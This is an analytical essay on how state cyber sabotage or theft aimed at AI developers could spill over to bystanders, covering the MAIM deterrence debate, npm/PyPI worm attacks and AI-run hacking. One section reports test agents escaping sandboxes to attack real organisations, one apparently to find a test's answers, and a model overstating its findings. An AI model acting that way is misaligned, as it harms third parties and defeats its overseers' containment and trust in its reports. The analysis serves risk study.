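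Stealing AI models may also make a state less inclined to sabotage their developers. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, points out that China could stay competitive by stealing American models even if its own industry fell behind. An unsigned reply beneath the article suggests counting this theft as "arguably a type of maiming attack," because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Delaney notes, however, that a country with fewer chips might not keep up even with the same models.

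If theft is a substitute for sabotage, better protection for model weights takes away the option that harms bystanders least. A government that can no longer catch up by stealing has more reason to slow its rival down. Good security also makes sabotage harder, so the net effect is unclear, but developers still have reason to plan for both theft and sabotage.

### Sabotage against a deadline

Quiet sabotage needs secrecy just as theft does. An operator who wants a training run to produce a disappointing model has to go unnoticed until the run ends, and a spreading wiper would expose the operation. Delaney mentions an even narrower method, in which China leaves the United States unable to trust American models for sensitive work by planting hidden flaws in them, or by falsely claiming to have done so, which would damage no computers.

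Quiet sabotage may not work, however. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers would probably notice interference because they track a model's performance closely during training. They could then restart from the last good version. MIRI also estimates that Stuxnet affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI computing is harder to destroy this way if it is spread over several sites with different hardware and owners, and staff who noticed an attack under way could switch off the power. MIRI concludes that sabotage would probably delay a determined rival without stopping it.

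A government under MAIM attacks when it believes time is running out, which matters for spillover. The trigger Hendrycks proposes is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics who think this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. It says most projections put it at months to years, which "would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt."

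Judging by past operations, an operator with only months to prepare would be rushed. Stuxnet took five years to prepare and the first attack on Ukraine's power grid took 19 months. NotPetya took six months, and it spread far beyond its target. A rushed operator would face the trade-off Maschmeyer describes, in which greater speed and intensity mean less control. The operator would also need intensity, because delaying one site does little if the rival can train elsewhere. Self-spreading malware is a tempting way to reach many sites quickly, but it is also the kind most likely to spread to other people's networks.

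Stuxnet's operators held back partly to keep the operation going. A government that expects a rival to dominate it permanently, and thinks it has one chance to prevent that, doesn't have that reason for restraint. It might regret damage to a cloud company's other customers and still accept it. The assumptions that an attacker can limit harm and wants to are then both at their weakest.

The best argument for this assumption is that a government could prepare long before any crisis. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that "cyber command does not need much excuse to develop attacks against AI data centers," and military hackers surely do study such targets in peacetime. Early preparation would leave time to write a target check like Stuxnet's. This might be fairly easy, because few organisations own thousands of specialised AI chips linked together, and the malware could stay inactive anywhere else.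 The check would spare a hospital's office network, but it would not easily distinguish a dangerous training run from a chatbot that runs on the same kind of chips and that many businesses may rely on.

Access prepared in advance also stops working as developers replace hardware and fix flaws, so an operator would have to keep renewing it for years without being discovered. A developer that found it might not be able to tell whether the intruders had come to steal or to sabotage. Preparation makes narrow sabotage possible, but a government whose access had just been discovered might have to improvise.

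### The dispute over deterrence by sabotage

Within weeks, RAND researchers published the first detailed criticism of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Michael Mazarr restated the argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, or that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war. He argues that each side would watch the other so anxiously that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

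Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and compare them with MAIM. They find that MAIM lacks four: a clear line that triggers a response, a reliable way to see when it has been crossed, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They consider the other three doubtful, including whether an attack would succeed. They also think the United States could deter the sabotage that MAIM threatens. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

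MIRI's criticism of MAIM bears most directly on spillover. It distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that would outweigh the benefits of success. MAIM starts as denial. But if sabotage can only delay a project, a rival that hopes to dominate the world will accept the delay. MIRI argues that the threat would then have to grow into punishment, including attacks on things unrelated to AI. A government whose limited attack failed would therefore have reason to widen it deliberately. MIRI also cites war games in which teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. In the games observed at the time of writing, this had not halted AI development, though MIRI acknowledges that the sample is limited.

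Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that governments would be tempted to sabotage each other with or without a doctrine. This is a fair point against critics who write as if MAIM created the temptation. It is a weaker defence of Hendrycks and Khoja's advice against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because following that advice would leave developers easier for anyone to attack.

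MAIM's proponents reply that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has wanted to test the threshold. They also say that MAIM can be useful without stopping a project, because escalating interference would slow it and force the rival to spend money on protection. MIRI agrees that sabotage could slow a project, but the two sides disagree about whether a slower race under constant sabotage is stable. Even a stable race of this kind would involve many operations over several years, and each would be another chance for harm to spread beyond its target.

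Delaney put numbers on the argument, using three conditional estimates. He gives 70% to China expecting near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives 60% to China taking action that delays American development by at least six months, and a further 60% to the United States then backing down. The product is his chance that MAIM describes the world:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

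For bystanders, the last factor matters less than the other two, because an attack can harm them whether or not the United States backs down afterwards. Leaving it out gives 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, though this includes cases in which the threat alone is enough. These numbers come from one researcher, who presents them as guesses.

The RAND researchers prefer to make attacks less useful. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while spreading out and hardening their systems. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict. Such promises are easy to break, and trust between the two governments is low, as Mazarr concedes. But dispersal and backups would help a victim recover from an accident as well as an attack,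 so they would be useful even if the attacker were careless.

### Spillover mistaken for an attack

An AI developer could lose its systems to an operation that had nothing to do with AI, as Merck lost systems to NotPetya, which was aimed at Ukraine. The developer's government would then have to decide whether a rival had begun to sabotage the country's AI programme. Conversely, sabotage meant for one developer could spread to banks and hospitals, and the government could mistake it for a general attack on the country.

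NotPetya suggests that in the first hours after an attack, it would not be clear who was responsible or whether the victims were the intended targets. Security companies traced how NotPetya spread within about a week, but Western governments took nearly eight months to name Russia, and people still disagree about whether the operators meant to hit foreign companies. It is also unclear whether the operators of HermeticWiper meant to hit its victims in Latvia and Lithuania.

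Malware that searched for AI chips before acting would be early evidence of sabotage, while an outbreak that began at hundreds of unrelated firms would suggest spillover. But an operator might attack unrelated firms as cover, as ESET thought possible with BadRabbit.

With evidence this ambiguous, a government would rely on what it already believed about its rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer and many other companies go offline together, and that this pattern is three times as likely after an accident as after deliberate sabotage of the developer. If the government had previously put the chance of sabotage at 5%, the pattern should lower its estimate to about 2%. If it had started at 50%, because its spies reported that the rival was alarmed about a training run, the same pattern should lower its estimate to 25%. A government that thought its survival was at stake might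 well act on a 25% chance of sabotage.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes a similar error that involves no malware, in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, concludes that it is racing towards superintelligence and attacks. Arnold thinks a government that feared a sudden breakthrough would also feel pressed to strike before its rival did. An unexplained outage at its leading developer would add to that pressure. Delaney warns that an attack on AI infrastructure "may be seen as more escalatory than intended," because that infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power.

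Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution," because the risk of sabotage can deter a developer whoever carries it out. That is true of deterrence by denial, since a company whose training runs keep failing may give up without knowing who is responsible. But they also want early attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line when other communication has failed. For that to work, the rival must know who attacked and why. If covert sabotage goes as planned, the rival learns neither, and spillover may mislead it.

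A government could solve part of this by privately admitting to a deliberate attack, but it would have more trouble convincing others that it was not behind an accident. The governments that blamed Russia for NotPetya did not believe its denial, and a truthful denial after the next incident might not be believed either. Making each side's readiness to sabotage widely known, as Hendrycks and his co-authors advise, would help a victim recognise a real attack, but it would also make an accident look more like an attack.

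The main reason for optimism is how governments have behaved so far. The accusations, sanctions and indictments over NotPetya came months or years after the attack, which left time to find out what had happened. But governments did not think the balance of power depended on Maersk's booking system, and one that believed this of an AI project would be less willing to wait eight months before responding. The worst misreading would probably involve the power supply. Hendrycks and his co-authors list power plants near a data centre as possible targets of an overt cyberattack. If such an attack also blacked out a city, the United States could see it as the kind of attack on critical infrastructure for which it has reserved the option of a nuclear response, even though the attacker had meant only to stop a training run.

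## How an operation against an AI developer could harm others

A cyberattack on an AI developer can harm people elsewhere only if something connects them to the developer. There are four main connections, and the evidence for them is uneven:

- **Shared software.** AI developers run the same public code as thousands of other companies, so anyone who tampers with it can reach all of them. Attackers did this several times in 2025 and 2026, mostly to steal passwords.
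- **Lost service.** If an attack takes a developer offline, the people and businesses that use its models lose them. This is mostly inference from NotPetya.
- **Stolen weights.** A thief could pass a model on, lose it or let others misuse it. This is also inference, though there is one good precedent.
- **AI agents.** Operators who let AI systems run an attack may find that those systems also attack somebody else. Agents have done this in tests, but no state operation is known to have gone wrong this way.

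### Shared software

Programmers rarely write all their own code and instead download packages of ready-made code from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Packages tend to use other packages, so a company can end up running code by hundreds of strangers. An attacker who takes over a package's publishing account can release a tampered version, and every computer set to fetch the newest release will install it. NotPetya's operators reached their victims in much the same way, but the registries are used worldwide, unlike M.E.Doc, which served one country.

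In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud got into more than 500 software packages, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). It collected passwords from programmers' computers, including those used to publish packages, and then released infected versions of other packages the programmers maintained. Shai-Hulud could spread between companies wherever one company's programmers used another's code, whereas NotPetya needed a network link.

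Variants kept appearing in 2026. Microsoft found one in more than 400 packages from unrelated publishers. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that a wave in May, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, got into more than 170 packages with a combined total of over 518 million downloads. Other attackers tampered with individual popular packages, including axios, which programs use to exchange data over the web, and LiteLLM, which connects applications to AI services.

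| Tampered software, 2026 | Available for | Blamed on | Known effect on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, 24 March | About 40 minutes | TeamPCP, a hacking group | Breach at a supplier of training data |
| axios, 31 March | 3 hours | Money-seeking group linked to North Korea | OpenAI replaced its Mac certificate |
| Mistral's software kits, 11–12 May | Roughly 3 hours | Mini Shai-Hulud worm | Mistral's kits carried malware to its customers |
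| Tensorlake's software kit, 8 October | Unclear (detected after about 11 minutes) | Shai-Hulud worm | – |
| LiteLLM, 21 October | 1¾ to 2½ hours | Nobody yet | – |

The axios case is the one linked to a government. In *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, Google security analysts Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) attribute it to a group tied to North Korea that hacks for money. The more popular of the two tampered versions belonged to a line downloaded over 100 million times a week, which would come to about 1.8 million downloads in the three hours. Far fewer computers must have been infected, because many downloads are repeats or older versions.

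The process OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps was among the systems that installed the tampered axios. It had access to a certificate that Macs use to check that an app comes from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the attackers probably did not get the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway and told everyone using its Mac apps to update them by 8 May.

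The attackers may have had no particular target, like WannaCry's makers, and wanted whatever they could steal from whoever installed the package. If so, OpenAI was not a bystander to an attack on someone else, though nothing suggests that the group singled it out. OpenAI had to replace its credentials because of an operation that apparently had nothing to do with AI.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that, six weeks after the axios attack, malware called Mini Shai-Hulud infected two employees' computers and took a limited set of credentials from internal code stores. Those stores also held signing certificates for OpenAI's products, so the company replaced the certificates and Mac users had to update again by 12 June. OpenAI had begun rolling out protections after the axios attack but had not yet reached these two computers. It found no evidence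 that the attackers had accessed customer data or altered its software.

The worm did more harm at Mistral, a French AI developer. Mistral (2026) traced the problem to one developer's computer and found no damage to its own infrastructure. But the worm led to the release of tampered versions of the software kits that customers use to connect their programs to Mistral's models. The npm versions could not run because the attackers had pointed them at a file that did not exist. The PyPI version ran and stole passwords from Linux computers that used it. Like M.E.Doc's maker, Mistral was a trusted supplier that passed malware on to its customers.

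Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Mistral AI and TanStack packages may have exposed GitHub* (2026) reported that Microsoft's analysts found the code delivered through Mistral's PyPI package mainly stole credentials but could also erase a computer. According to dev.ua, the program had a one-in-six chance of erasing everything on machines in Israel or Iran, and stopped if it found a Russian-language system. Whoever wrote it included the kind of location check that the GRU left out of NotPetya, and used it partly to choose whose data to destroy. Many criminals spare Russian-language computers, so that exemption is weak evidence of who was responsible.

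In some of these cases, the malware infected an AI developer's supplier instead of the developer. Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and the tampered LiteLLM release of March reached its systems. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed a breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. That number is plausible, since Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock linked data stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco. A hacking gang has claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, but Mercor has not confirmed this.

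How far such an attack spreads depends mostly on how soon somebody notices. The Tensorlake kit, which programmers use to run AI agents in isolation, averages about 12,000 downloads a week. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), an article by a London law firm, says that researchers spotted the tampered release in about 11 minutes, and npm removed it afterwards. At the usual rate, downloads in those 11 minutes would come to

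12,000 × 11 ÷ 10,080 minutes in a week ≈ 13 downloads.

Customers can protect themselves by fixing the exact version of each package they use, known as "pinning", or by refusing any release less than a few days old. OpenAI blamed the axios incident on a signing process that did neither. Waiting a single day would probably have kept out every tampered release in the table. In March, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reassured customers who ran its official image, a ready-to-run copy of the program, because the image used pinned versions, but in October the attackers tampered with the image itself.

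A waiting period before installing new software versions works against thieves who act quickly. It would not have stopped NotPetya, whose operators first put their back door into M.E.Doc 74 days before they used it. A government that wanted to reach an AI developer's customers could be as patient, and nobody would see the tampered version misbehave until the government chose to act. The evidence shows that malware can travel through shared software to AI developers, and through them to others, but it is still an inference that a state would use this route to destroy data.

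### Loss of service

An attack that stops a developer's servers also stops everything its customers have built on them. OpenAI had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, while few people ever dealt with Maersk directly.

NotPetya offers one way to guess the cost. Imagine that a wiper takes an AI developer's service offline for ten days, and that repairs and lost revenue cost the developer $500 million. The figure is invented. If customers lose four times as much, the ratio in the New York Fed study of NotPetya, then

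customer loss = 4 × $500 million = $2 billion,

and the total is $2.5 billion. Spread over 1.2 billion users, the customer loss is about $1.70 each. In practice it would fall mainly on businesses that had built the model into their products, and most individuals would lose nothing they could put a price on.

The ratio may not apply to an operation against an AI developer at all. It is already weak, because the customer losses in the study seem to be based on a misread unit. It also comes from shipping, drugs and food, where customers wait for goods, and the study covered only large companies.

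A bigger problem is that the ratio of customers' losses to the developer's depends on which part of the developer the attack hits. Sabotage that ruins a training run could cost the developer the same $500 million, but customers would lose nothing that month because the existing models would keep working. An attack on the servers that answer customers' requests might cost the developer $20 million in refunds and its customers $500 million, a ratio of 25. A single multiplier is therefore not much use for estimating customers' losses from an attack on an AI developer.

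An AI developer's customers may also find it easier to switch than Maersk's did. In the New York Fed study, customers with plenty of other suppliers escaped measurable loss, and several companies sell access to comparable AI models. A business that connects through a tool such as LiteLLM can send its requests to a different developer without rewriting much code, although the tool is one more piece of shared software that an attacker can tamper with. Switching works well if one developer goes down and its rivals have computers to spare, but they might well run short if a large share of 1.2 billion users moved at once. Switching also works badly if the attack hits a cloud company that several developers rent from.

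My guess would be meaningless without knowing these things, and so would anyone's.

Four is probably too high for an outage of a day or two at one developer, but could be too low for a long outage at a shared cloud company.

No government appears to have knocked an AI developer's service offline with a cyberattack, so there are no losses to measure. The nearest documented case is the Mercor breach, where the disruption came from lost trust. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, citing WIRED, reports that Meta stopped its projects with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its work but checked whether its training data had leaked. Mercor says it handles more than $2 million a day in payments to its contractors. Some of those contractors presumably lost work because of a flaw in a program they didn't know about.

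A developer can limit the harm from an outage by running its service from several sites that do not share administrator accounts, so that one stolen password cannot stop them all. It can also recover faster than a factory. A vaccine plant that stops for weeks loses those weeks of production, but a developer that has kept a clean copy of its finished model can load the files onto clean machines.

### Stolen weights in other hands

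The theft of an AI developer's model weights would at first affect only the developer. Others would be harmed later, if the model reached people who used it to write malware, run frauds or get help with weapons. Unlike the harm from NotPetya, this harm could occur without any computers being disabled.

A stolen copy of a model is more dangerous than an ordinary account because the developer can't see or restrict how anyone uses it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains the difference using models whose makers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users run these models on their own hardware, where they can remove the safety training. Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, found and banned accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, but it could not do the same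 to people running a stolen copy.

EternalBlue, the leaked NSA exploit that both WannaCry and NotPetya used, is a good precedent for how a stolen AI model could harm others. The NSA is one of the world's best-resourced spy agencies, but it could not keep the exploit secret, and the leak led to attacks that harmed hospitals in England. A state that stole an AI model would also struggle to keep it secret, and its spy agency may be less careful than the NSA. A leaked model would be harder to deal with in one respect, because no update can disable it, whereas Microsoft could fix the flaw that EternalBlue used and so protect updated computers.

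Three things make the comparison less alarming. A government that has stolen a model has good reasons to keep it to itself, since sharing it would lose the government its advantage and reveal the theft. EternalBlue was small enough for anyone to run, whereas the largest models take up terabytes and need expensive chips. And if better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, a model that leaks two years after its theft could by then be matched with about an eighth of the computing power originally needed.

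The extra harm from a leak also depends on what is already public. The Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight model Kimi K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some of them at particular tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch. If that is right, a criminal would gain little from a stolen model only slightly better than Kimi K3. A criminal would gain a lot from a model that could do something dangerous that no public model can, which is also the kind of model a government would most want.

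No state is confirmed to have stolen a leading developer's weights and then lost control of them. The evidence that this could harm others is therefore the EternalBlue precedent and the well-established fact that people can remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights. The developer's main protection is to prevent the theft, because it can do little afterwards.

### Attacks run by AI agents

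An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Governments have started to use agents for hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people intervening for a handful of decisions.

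That operation seems to have stayed confined to its targets. People chose the thirty organisations, the aim was spying, and Claude's reported mistakes were harmless, such as claiming to have found secret information that was in fact public. But this account comes from the company whose product was misused, and outsiders have had little evidence to check it against.

In 2026, several developers learned that models they were testing had attacked real organisations. The tests were meant to measure the models' hacking ability on practice targets cut off from the internet. None of these attacks was a state operation, so they are evidence only of how well such tools stay within their assigned scope.

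The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's working machines, according to SC Media, and reached private files and credentials. The agents also exploited OpenAI's internal systems, and the wider campaign caused an outage of research infrastructure. According to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, OpenAI had set a hacking test that the model could not solve directly, and the attack was apparently a search for the answers. Two OpenAI researchers later told a security conference that models had been misbehaving on the company's servers for two months before the attack.

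OpenAI was slow to realise what its agents had done. According to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack, and OpenAI revealed some days later that its own models were responsible. A government whose agents strayed in this way might deny an attack in good faith, which would add to the confusion over spillover described earlier.

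The other incidents were smaller:

- Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. In one case, SC Media reports, a model published a malicious package on PyPI that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and it then got into a security company's infrastructure.
- Meta said in August that one of its models had broken into another company's service. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, cite a report that the model also altered that company's internal systems.
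- The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed in August that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The project's owner read the code and rejected it.

Pardesi and Dey distinguish the failures at Anthropic and Meta, where a mistake in setting up the test left the models connected to the internet, from the one at OpenAI, where an agent found its own way out. The set-up mistakes are evidence less about the agents than about the people running them, who had drawn the boundary in the wrong place. That is not very comforting, because military hackers make such mistakes too.

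These cases are not a forecast. The testers had asked the models to hack, often with the usual safeguards switched off, and according to Understanding AI, the public versions would almost certainly refuse. The known damage was also much smaller than NotPetya's.

As in the tests, a government would switch off the safeguards or use a model without any. More importantly, it could not cut its agents off from the internet, because they would need it to reach the target. The main barrier in the tests would therefore be missing from the start, leaving only the agents' instructions to contain them. According to the roundup that SC Media summarises, instructions alone cannot reliably contain an agent.

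Numbers make this harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator sends out 1,000 agents and that each has a 99% chance of staying within scope, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. Raising each agent's reliability to 99.9% brings the chance up only to 37%. Real agents may not act independently, since they can collude, as Understanding AI notes, so the true figure could be better or much worse. But an operator who sends out hundreds of agents should expect some to wander off.

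NotPetya followed fixed code and could not detect that it had reached a hospital. An AI agent, however, can read the name on a login page, work out whose network it is on and stop. With good instructions, limited credentials and a person approving each new target, agents might do the careful checking that took Stuxnet's designers years with much less work. Nobody has publicly shown this in a real operation, and it depends on the operator wanting to do it.

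The victims of a stray agent might also defend themselves better than NotPetya's victims could. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used AI models in its own investigation, although it had to use open-weight ones because Claude's safeguards wrongly flagged its work as an attack.

### What is different from 2017

Unlike NotPetya, quiet theft of a model's weights does not spread by itself or destroy anything. The worms of 2025 and 2026 make this difference less clear, because Shai-Hulud was built for theft and also spread by itself.

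Some versions could also destroy data. iTnews' *Mini Shai-Hulud worm injects disk wiper into Microsoft Azure PyPI package* reports that the security firm Aikido found that three tampered versions of a Microsoft package downloaded malicious code containing a wiper. Mishcon de Reya describes a version that could delete a victim's files if the victim cancelled a stolen password. The people behind these worms seem to want mainly credentials and money, but a state that wanted to destroy data would need to develop few new techniques.

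Theft also spreads harm more slowly. Larsen and colleagues warned that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets might be circulating after the attacks of March 2026 and could lead to further break-ins and extortion. Nolan points to 2023, when a criminal gang exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to breach hundreds of organisations. The breaches affected nearly 100 million people, and the extortion went on for months. NotPetya did nearly all its damage on the first day, whereas passwords stolen through an AI developer's software would stay useful until somebody changed them.

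A public registry can withdraw a tampered package for everyone at once, as PyPI did with LiteLLM in March after about 40 minutes. This gives defenders an advantage they lacked in 2017, when nobody could withdraw NotPetya once it was inside Merck.

Company networks may also be better divided now. The May worm reached two computers at OpenAI and one at Mistral, while NotPetya hit more than 40,000 at Merck. But the May worm targeted credentials and publishing accounts, not every machine on the office network, so these incidents hardly tested the internal barriers. The OpenAI and Mistral figures also come from the companies themselves.

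Backups are the least certain improvement. Many companies have probably read about the failure of Maersk's domain controllers, but an AI developer could still lose every copy of a model at once if the same administrator accounts control them all. Outsiders cannot tell which developers have avoided this problem.
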